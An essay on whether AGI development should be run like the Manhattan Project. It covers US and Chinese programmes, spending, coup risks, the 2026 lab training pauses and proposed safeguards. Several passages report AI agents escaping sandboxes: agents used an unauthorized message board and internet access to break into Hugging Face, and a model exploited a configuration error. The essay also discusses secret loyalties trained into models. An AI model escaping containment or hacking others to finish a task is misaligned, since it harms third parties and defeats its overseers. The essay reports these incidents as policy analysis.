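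The political argument is that elected officials, not company executives, should control a technology this powerful. Adam Thierer rejects it in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he describes calls for central management or government ownership as a familiar reaction to every major new technology, though that doesn't make them wrong. A better objection is that a government can control a project without public oversight. Roosevelt controlled the bomb project, but hardly anyone in Congress knew about it. The political argument therefore favors a project that Congress can inspect, which conflicts with the security argument for secrecy.

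### Would rivals let it finish?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to interfere rather than wait for permanent defeat. They could plant agents in the project, hack the training run, damage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would be based on the assumption that rivals will accept falling behind, when it might provoke them to escalate.

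Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a standoff would require each country to see how far its rivals had got and be able to disrupt them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments in. Aschenbrenner wanted a project that could shut out Chinese intelligence. If it did, Beijing would lose its best evidence that the United States was not about to win, and might attack on a guess. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably watch and disrupt projects now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

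The objection that rivals would attack or sabotage a state-led AGI project is plausible but unproven. Bombing a data center could start a war, so a rival unsure how close the project was might wait. The Soviet Union used its agents inside Los Alamos to copy the bomb, not to sabotage it. Spying is also less risky for a country that thinks it can catch up. The threat would be greatest for a project whose leaders openly aimed at dominance, and Beijing could see an allied project as just as hostile as an American one. An international laboratory that included China would remove much of the motive for sabotage. But if Washington and Beijing trusted each other enough to share a laboratory, they might also be able to agree to slow down.

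### The questions MIRI asks

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, define a US National Project as one in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain control over everyone else's AI development. They compare it with a "light-touch" approach, which resembles today's arrangement of mostly private companies with few rules.

MIRI rates the national project low for misuse by outsiders, but high for war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control of the AI itself. It rates the light-touch approach high for misuse and loss of control, and medium for the other two risks. By these ratings, a national project would reduce the danger from terrorists and increase the danger from governments, but would not change the risk of losing control, which MIRI fears most. The ratings are judgments, and MIRI was unlikely to rate a national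 race favorably because it wants an international halt to frontier development.

Their questions are useful even to people who disagree with the ratings. They ask how the government would measure its lead, how it would bring in other American companies and perhaps foreign ones, and how it would turn better AI into a decisive advantage without starting a war. They also ask what safety plan would let a project notice that its strategy had become too dangerous, and how it could then change course. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had the job of asking whether its strategy had become too dangerous. That job would be easiest to assign before a project started, when its leaders had less to lose from the answer.

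### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) named Apollo as an inspiration too.

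The program is about using AI in science. The order requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI tools in one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own, such as testing a hypothesis or running an experiment. The secretary of energy is in charge of the work, and the president's science adviser leads the mission and coordinates the other agencies. The government therefore directs the building of some specialized models, but the order does not require anyone to build AGI, nor does it put the companies trying to build it under federal command.

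The order also supplied no money, and it repeatedly makes the work depend on congressional appropriations. The Department of Energy's first call for proposals offered $293 million. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest was a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear facilities more quickly and cheaply. The department could still cancel any selection while it negotiated the terms.

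In October the Department of Energy announced another $159 million for 12 projects at a more advanced stage, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of the 12 will simulate an experimental fusion device, and another will use AI to design and run particle accelerators. Grants like these are a normal way to support research, and no one could combine their results into a frontier model.

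The larger sums are promises. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that in July the administration extended the mission to more than 15 agencies and announced a $5 billion federal commitment. On October 8, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion more. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, describes the pledges as AI tools and computing credits, so their stated value depends partly on what the companies charge.

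These pledges show how little the mission resembles a state AGI project. During the war, DuPont ran a government-owned plutonium plant, whereas government scientists in the Genesis Mission get their most advanced general models from the companies that own them. The mission is also public, with published awards and an open budget, although the annual report that the order requires goes to the president, not Congress.

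### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The names of the newer initiatives are misleading. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people, but Trump has ordered federal officials to say "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The Department of Energy described the Genesis Mission as AI for science in July and as super intelligence for science in October, without changing the mission's work.

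On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, which in effect leaves enforcement to the companies.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, it will coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.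 Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Press reports of the launch don't mention a separate budget or any power to give companies orders. But the members have considerable powers in their own departments, and a group this senior could take on a larger role.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It coordinates investigations and lawsuits, advises on legislation and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said then that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This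 suggests that the government isn't preparing to take over the laboratories.

Presidents can also influence companies without using formal powers. That same month, Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Huang got his job back 11 days after resigning.

### China

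China's government is more deeply involved in its AI industry, but it has not announced a single AGI project either. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are mostly about getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. The state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in early 2025, and it supports research institutes that train models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But private companies such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, build the best-known Chinese models. Companies must register their chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and the Chinese government could put far more pressure on them than the US government can on OpenAI.

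| Program or body | What the government directs | What it funds | What it coordinates or advises on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | A scientific platform and specialized models | Nearly 300 research projects | AI for science at more than 15 agencies |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing | Companies' own controls and audits |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Federal AI policy |
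| China's central government | State institutes and rules for releasing models | Chips, research and AI companies | Adoption of AI across the economy |

None of these arrangements is known to put a government in charge of building a general frontier model. Either country might have a secret project, and the Manhattan Project shows that a lack of public evidence does not rule one out. A data center that used several gigawatts would be hard to hide, but its purpose could be kept secret, as Hanford's was even though people could see the site.

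The United States has approved large chip sales to China, which does not look much like a race for dominance. According to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Belfield's allied project would depend on withholding such chips from countries outside the agreement, so approvals on this scale would weaken the main incentive to join. Members of both parties in Congress now want stricter limits.

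### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When they take over in January, they will control the appropriations the Genesis Mission depends on. Their stated plans mainly concern oversight of AI companies, chip exports and the industry's links to the White House. Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill that would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. An association of business leaders wants the government to have the power to stop companies from releasing catastrophically risky models. All of these measures would regulate private developers rather than create a state project.

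The mission itself may be fairly safe. Applications came from all 50 states, so many legislators represent a university or laboratory that hopes for a grant, and programs spread this widely have been hard to cancel.

It is not yet clear who in Congress would be responsible for oversight. Senator Chris Van Hollen supports a joint committee on AI, structured like the one that oversaw atomic energy after 1946, but on December 1 Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over him as their leader. Schumer had not said whether he wanted one. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

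## How closely would an AGI project resemble the bomb and moon programs?

No government is openly building AGI, so we can only compare the bomb and moon programs with what private companies were doing in late 2026 and what a state project would probably look like. The table applies the six features drawn from Mumford to the companies and to the state project. Its last column is a forecast that assumes a secret national project, the design closest to the Manhattan Project.

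| Feature | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Frontier AI in 2026 | Secret national AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central command | Strong from late 1942, though companies and scientists changed the plan | Fairly strong within NASA; Congress controlled the money | None over the industry; strong within some companies | Strong |
| Closed knowledge | Strong | Weak | Mixed: companies hide their methods but sell the product | Strong |
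| Replaceable human parts | Strong in the factories, weak among leading scientists | Mixed | Growing, as AI agents take over tasks | Strong for most staff |
| Mass mobilization | 125,000 people at the peak | Over 400,000 people at the peak | Very large in money, fairly small in laboratory staff | Much the same |
| A product valued beyond its use | Partly: officials hoped for a diplomatic advantage | Strong | Weak: most customers pay for useful work | Likely, if the goal is to be first |
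| Growth beyond the original purpose | Partly: work continued after Germany's defeat | Weak for the moon landings, stronger for NASA | Hard to judge without an agreed purpose | Likely, for the same reason |

The AI industry as a whole is not a megamachine, because nobody commands it. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, counts around five leading American companies racing one another, while the United States and China run a second race. A single company comes closer, but its engineers know what they are making and can take their skills to a competitor. They can also complain, whereas Rotblat could not even tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the laboratories of gambling with everyone's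 lives.

A government takeover of AGI development would affect secrecy more than any other feature of the megamachine. Customers and outside researchers now find many of a model's faults by using it. A secret project would lose most of those testers, and scientists who quit might face prosecution for explaining why they left. An international laboratory would be quite different, because its member states could inspect the work and outvote one another.

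### How the money compares

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American output in their peak years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected in October to make between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. American output in 2025 was about $30.8 trillion, which is the sum of the quarterly figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026). Taking the middle of the companies' range:

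$730 billion ÷ $30,800 billion = 2.4 percent

The economy has grown since then. If output in 2026 is 5 percent higher than in 2025, the share falls to just under 2.3 percent. That is still more than five times the peak share of either government program.

The comparison somewhat overstates spending on AI, because the money goes to many products. Amazon's chief executive said his company's share would also go to robotics and satellites, Quartz reported. Some of the data centers are outside the United States, and no company publishes how much it spends on pursuing AGI. Even so, if a little under a fifth of the money goes to frontier AI, the effort already matches the bomb project at its height, relative to the size of the economy. The total also leaves out other companies, such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88 billion in 2026.

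AI spending may also last longer. Spending on the Manhattan Project fell sharply soon after its peak, and spending on Apollo fell by more than a third in four years. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports that analysts expect the largest data center companies to invest roughly 3 percent of American output every year from 2027 to 2029. He puts the telecommunications boom at 1.2 percent in 2000 and the housing boom at 6.6 percent in 2005. Both ended badly for their investors, so the forecast for AI could easily be wrong. AI looks more like one of these private booms than like either government program in the size and source of its funding.

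### What a government would be taking over

In 1942 Groves had to persuade DuPont to build the plutonium plants, and the company accepted a fee of one dollar beyond its costs to avoid being accused of profiting from the war. The AI companies began their work without a request from the government and hope to profit from it enormously. According to the editors' note on Ferguson's essay, Anthropic filed in June for a public stock offering that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. The Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion in today's dollars, by a Reuters estimate that TechRadar repeats, which is less than 4 percent of that valuation.

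AI also earns revenue while companies are still developing it. According to Ynet, Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion, and Google's Gemini has a billion users. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links the growth to demand for AI. By contrast, the Manhattan Project had one customer and Apollo had nothing to sell. Few people outside the aerospace industry probably noticed any change in their lives when Webb ended Saturn V production, whereas users of a popular AI service would complain the same day if a government closed it.

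An AGI would be much easier to copy than a bomb. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* points out that governments can track nuclear materials far better than the components of AI, and that companies are spreading AI into almost every part of the economy. Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers needed four more years to build their own, largely because they had to build mines and reactors to get the plutonium. A spy who stole a model's weights would give his government the finished product. That government would still need advanced chips to run the model, which is one reason export controls on chips matter so much, but it would not have to build the equivalent of Hanford's plutonium reactors.

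Apollo's goal was to land on the moon and return safely, and Groves's was to build a working bomb, but people who want AGI disagree about what it is. According to Common Dreams, Trump told a reporter in September that "Whoever wins AI wins," but an official couldn't tell from that when the race was over. A state project with this goal could announce success early to please its sponsors, or keep asking for money indefinitely because a rival might still be ahead. A government could avoid much of this by giving the project a narrower task that outsiders could check, though the result might no longer count as AGI.

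Finally, AI developers understand their product less well than the physicists understood theirs. Mint published an argument that the two undertakings are "polar opposites" because the government began the bomb project, supervised it and knew exactly what science was involved. This gives the government too much credit, since Truman knew very little and the physicists themselves were unsure of the details. Before the July 1945 test, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion, with guesses from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The bomb yielded around 20,000. But they knew from theory why it should explode and what it could not do, such as design other bombs.

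Nobody has a comparable theory for a large AI model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and its developers then discover many of its abilities by testing it. This weakens the comparison with Mumford's priesthood, which kept knowledge from the public. AI companies can keep their methods secret, but they don't know the answers to some of the most important questions about their own models.

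### The argument over the analogy

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in September 2026, accepts that nuclear weapons and AI both leave dangerous decisions to very few people. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that others may use to cause great harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. She concludes that relying on corporate goodwill is not a sound policy and that the public needs regulation covering every developer.

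Gibbons also compares the security of the two technologies. American nuclear planners use the word "surety" for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control, so that nobody steals one or fires one by accident. AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. She argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same protection as warheads, and she doubts that companies can provide it while selling access.

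Her argument about surety is stronger than her argument about democratic control, which fits today's nuclear arsenal better than the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt was an elected president too, but none of the safeguards she lists affected the decision to bomb Hiroshima. They could also fail to affect decisions in a secret AGI project.

The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people reach for historical comparisons because they are comforting. Anyone who compares AI to the nuclear arms race already knows that the world survived it. In his *Financial Times* column that week, Tooze called the Manhattan Project the ideal example of industrial policy run by the state and its experts, whereas AI came out of Silicon Valley after research budgets had shifted from the government to companies. Its main figures are businesspeople with huge conflicts of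 interest. When they warn of catastrophe, people immediately suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their own position. He also repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash.

Recent financial results support Tooze's view that AI now depends on Wall Street. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more cash than their businesses brought in, after a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports. These bonds were investment-grade, so Tooze's phrase "junk bonds" is unfair to the biggest spenders. Investors can also hold a company back as well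 as push it on, whereas Groves had no investors to restrain him. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after they published these results.

Tooze's contrast between businesspeople and the "ascetic bombmakers" of Los Alamos also works better for 1943 than for the Cold War. *Strange Stability* (2026), a review of a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, describes experts who advised the government, argued for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. Tooze grants that contractors did their best to keep Washington alarmed. Conflicts of interest are therefore an old problem, but the people who have them now own the technology, and a state project that relied on their companies would inherit those conflicts.

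Others still find the analogy apt, for different reasons. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, applies it to the Genesis Mission, which she expects to start a scientific revolution by taking control of science from its established bureaucracy. That may be what the administration wants, but the mission mostly awards grants, which is not how Groves built Hanford. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China is applying the project's lessons, talent and steady research funding, while America risks forgetting them. This advice is reasonable, but it would suit almost any scientific program and gives no reason to put one general in charge.

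The analogy is easiest to defend when it compares the races between rivals rather than how the projects were organized. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that in 1945, as now, scientists warned of catastrophe, officials promised prosperity and rival powers refused to slow down. An essay in Common Dreams opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, warning that work on the original continued after the German threat had largely faded. The comparison is sound here because people's behavior when they believe a rival is close behind does not depend on who owns the factories. The bomb project is therefore a poor model for organizing AI research, but its history is a good reason to keep checking whether the threat from a rival is real.

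### Who does the work

Mumford expected the modern megamachine to need fewer and fewer people. In the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, he predicted a planet-wide structure "designed for automatic operation", which would have no workers to disobey orders.

AI companies are trying to move in this direction. They use agents to write software, and OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Progress is hard to judge from outside because most figures on how much work the agents do come from the companies themselves.

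A company's figure for how much of its code AI writes is also easy to misread. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build, reviewing results and talking to colleagues. If agents take over 80 percent of the coding, they take over 40 percent of the engineer's week, and the engineer then spends some of that time checking what they wrote.

A state AGI project would need far fewer scientists and programmers than the bomb and moon programs needed workers. Aschenbrenner imagined a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The project would still depend on people who build data centers, run power stations and make chips, often in Taiwan. These people work for many companies that also serve other customers, so the project could draw on hundreds of thousands of them without employing them. Few would need to know the project existed, and those who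 did know would have less chance to object than a large staff would.

The big technology companies do not yet show a simple pattern of machines replacing people. Alphabet, Google's parent, increased its staff by almost 8 percent over the year to about 205,000, while Microsoft offered as many as 60,000 employees voluntary departure. Most of these employees have no role in frontier research, and companies cut jobs for many reasons, including to pay for data centers.

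The recent behavior of AI agents casts doubt on Mumford's prediction about obedience. In July 2026 OpenAI gave agents a cybersecurity task that its designers thought was impossible, in a supposedly sealed environment. According to Gibbons, the agents set up an unauthorized message board, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, divided into teams, found a way onto the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face to get the information they needed. Unlike a worker who refuses an order, they were trying to finish the job. A strike would still have been easier for their managers to deal with, because strikers refuse to work openly.

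## Could a state AGI project escape the control of those who launched it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their developer's control, and agents in a government laboratory could do the same. But a state AGI project could also escape control without any AI misbehaving. It could continue after its original purpose had gone, as the Manhattan Project did after Germany surrendered, or a few people inside it could use it to take power. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. An AI that always obeyed its operators would never escape their control, but it would also obey them if they were planning a coup.

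### When the rival falls behind

Suppose in 2028 the president and Congress charter a secret project to build AGI before China does. The project moves the best researchers from the leading companies to one guarded site. Congress hides the money in the defense budget, and only eight congressional leaders know its purpose. Two years later, intelligence analysts conclude that China has fallen three years behind and mostly turned to factory robots.

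The president, the project's director and perhaps the eight legislators would receive this intelligence, but need-to-know rules would probably keep it from the researchers. The director could reasonably reply that China might be hiding a second program and that a mistake would be disastrous. Groves insisted on complete proof about Germany for over a year on much the same grounds, and it is nearly impossible to prove that a rival has no secret project.

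As Winner's theory predicts, the director would also have a new mission to propose, such as making the American lead permanent, hunting for terrorists or designing weapons. Some of this might be worth doing, so continuing the project would not by itself show that momentum had taken over. A better sign would be that nobody in charge could say what event would end the project. Budget officials and rival agencies might object, but only the few with clearance could, and outside experts could not criticize a purpose they did not know about.

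Other patterns from Winner's list would make stopping harder. By 2030 the armed services would be using the project's models every day and would not want to lose them. The government might also control the market. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act might let a president reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far the act goes. If a president did this, a later one would have no other companies to turn to.

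Congress would still have to renew the funding. Legislators could stop Apollo and the Texas collider because the costs were in the open budget, the rival had faded and no powerful customer needed the product. In this example the rival has also faded, but hardly anyone knows it, the budget is secret and the customers are generals, so the project would be much harder to end than Apollo. The president could end it with an order, but would have to give up an expensive lead based on a report that the project's own director disputed.

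### A few people and a great many machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the British research organization Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to take power. Anyone seizing a government has needed the help of many people, because the attempt collapses if enough soldiers refuse to obey or enough officials refuse to work. AI could remove this need in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who trains the models could build in a secret loyalty, and the army might then adopt them without noticing it. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

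A successful state project would create the third situation on purpose, since its aim is to have something nobody else has. Hadshar and Davidson considered centralization in a rough research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it very unclear whether merging the Western projects would do more good than harm. According to Forethought, they tentatively guess that it would do more harm, because it would concentrate power.

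The companies already provide a small example of how unevenly machine labor can be distributed among people. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, while those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). A heavy user was directing nearly twelve times as much machine work as a typical colleague. This work was AI research and does not resemble a private army, but the heavy users needed only a larger computing budget to expand it, without having to persuade a dozen more people to work for them.

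A coup would probably not be easy, because software alone can't hold a capital city, and an AI that designed a new weapon would still need a factory to make it. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that a handful of technology companies already have a worrying amount of power, so leaving AGI to them wouldn't avoid the problem. A president already commands the armed forces, so the danger AI adds depends on how many people it replaces who might have disobeyed the president.

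### Staff who cannot quit

The earlier programs had to keep their workers, which is why Hanford's operators got decent houses and even Beria was careful with his best physicists. A project whose research was done by AI systems would not need to make such concessions, because those systems need no housing and can't leave for a university.

Workers would have much less power to stop the project by refusing to take part. In the earlier example of the uranium plant with three jobs and one substitute, two refusals were enough to stop the bomb. If the substitute is an AI model, managers can run as many copies as they have chips for, and refusals by all three workers might delay the plant by only a few hours. Leaks would become rarer as fewer people knew anything worth leaking. The project would still lose a person's skill when they resigned, but that loss would matter less each year as the models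 improved.

Some of this loss could be offset. AI agents leave records of their actions, and an inspector with access to those records would know more than any witness remembers. Developers can also train a model to refuse illegal orders. Every copy should then refuse, whereas plotters who need soldiers can look for a regiment more willing to obey. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, so control over who may retrain the models would matter about as much as control over who commands the troops.

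Human supervisors would also have trouble keeping up. If automated research made development thirty times faster, Hastings-Woodhouse thinks people might have to spend at least thirty times as many hours reviewing the work. She wants the project to set a hard limit on how much AI may speed up research. Such a limit is sensible, but the project would face pressure to relax it as soon as someone reported that China had none.

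*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from one project to a whole society, and argues that people could lose control without a coup or a rebellious AI. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens, and those that still rely on people fall behind those that don't. If this is right, a state with enough AI could stop providing the material comforts that Mumford called a "magnificent bribe".

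Countries that live on oil are a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens, because their governments need less from taxpayers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions that are already in place can therefore survive at least some loss of this dependence. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Norway's government still needs Norwegian teachers, police officers and soldiers, and a government with AGI might not.

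### The case for one project

Private competition may have more momentum than any state program. Each company fears losing customers and investors to the others, and no single person can call off the race. The work also creates jobs that give workers and politicians a reason to support it. OpenAI announced that it was joining an 8-gigawatt development in southern Ohio in the same newsletter issue that discussed pacing its models. It expects the site to support 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones. As with Apollo, most of the jobs come during construction, so politicians will face pressure from construction workers well before they face much from the operators.

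A single project could set one standard for when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this its main advantage over companies, which are likely to weaken their safety rules under competition. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer is getting ahead. Hadshar and Davidson think merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them. They are less sure about China, which might respond to a larger American lead by racing less or by speeding up.

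Having fewer projects also means fewer chances for an accident. If each of five companies had a 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent

With one project, the chance would be 5 percent. The real difference is probably smaller, because companies that use similar methods would tend to fail or succeed together. The calculation also assumes that the single project is as careful as each company. If haste raised its risk to 25 percent, merging the companies would have made the world less safe.

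The weak point in the case for a single AGI project is that its leaders would have to want to slow down. The project could do so without losing a domestic race, but a government would most likely have set it up to win a foreign one.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies were able to stop work, at least briefly. OpenAI halted work twice after its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic halted some of its work after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

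| Company and time | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

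OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for the summer halt, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. After the two weeks, smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The company judged its safeguards sufficient and said it would release the model soon, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

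The September halt came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found several ways, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The company patched the holes and restarted on October 1, but announced this only about three weeks later. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

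Anthropic described its own halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had resumed most of the work under new safeguards by September 1.

The companies made these decisions themselves. No regulator ordered them to stop or had to agree before they started again. Still, the pauses are evidence that private competition can be interrupted. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But neither company stopped long enough to lose its place. A two-week halt costs money, but no company has tried a two-year halt, which could put it out of business.

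Over 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to SmarterX, a company blog. The companies joined the letter too, and in September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace. President Trump refused, and the Associated Press reported that month that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A president who would not slow the companies down would be unlikely to pause a project of his own. A single project is attractive because the government could stop it, but that power might well go unused.

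### Safeguards and the failures they answer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should run an AGI project and considers only how to make one less dangerous. She proposes setting stopping conditions in advance. The project would have to report a worrying ability well before that ability reached the level that required a halt. At four points in each model's life, starting before training, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

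Nobody at Los Alamos had to make such an argument after Germany surrendered. But Hastings-Woodhouse's stopping conditions mostly concern what the AI can do, while the bomb project lost its original reason because Germany could not build a bomb. She wants detailed plans for five crises, including China building AGI first, a theft of the model and an attempted coup from inside the project. Her list leaves out the possibility that China drops out of the race. A charter could fill this gap by ending the project's funding on a fixed date unless the president showed Congress that the rival was still close. In 1945 Truman could have cited the war with Japan as a good reason to continue, so this rule might not have stopped the bomb, but it would have made someone give that reason openly.

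Evidence about the rival would have to come from people with no stake in the project. Groves both ran the bomb project and decided when he had enough proof about Germany. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a separate office assess the rival, so that the builders could not exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. Two such offices would be better, since the Army and Navy corrected the Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles mainly because they were competing with it.

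Outside evaluators address the failure of the Atomic Energy Commission, which judged the safety of the industry it promoted and hid unwelcome evidence. Companies have the same conflict of interest. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI risks, later found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Evaluators would matter more in a secret project, where outside companies might never notice an escape. But unless the law gave them access, they would see only what the project let them see.

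The paper proposes less for Congress. Legislators would create the project's board and could receive an inspector general's findings twice a year, but most warnings would go to the board and the White House. Briefings alone would repeat the mistake of 1944, when the few informed legislators could not check what they heard. Members would need expert staff with clearances and a real vote on funding. Choosing some members from states without a large data center would also help, because the committee that oversaw atomic energy was well informed but just as eager as the commission for the industry to grow.

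Protected dissent would have given Rotblat and the signers of Szilard's petition a hearing. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which a panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, must settle the complaint. A representative can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and the employee can appeal. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but this is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

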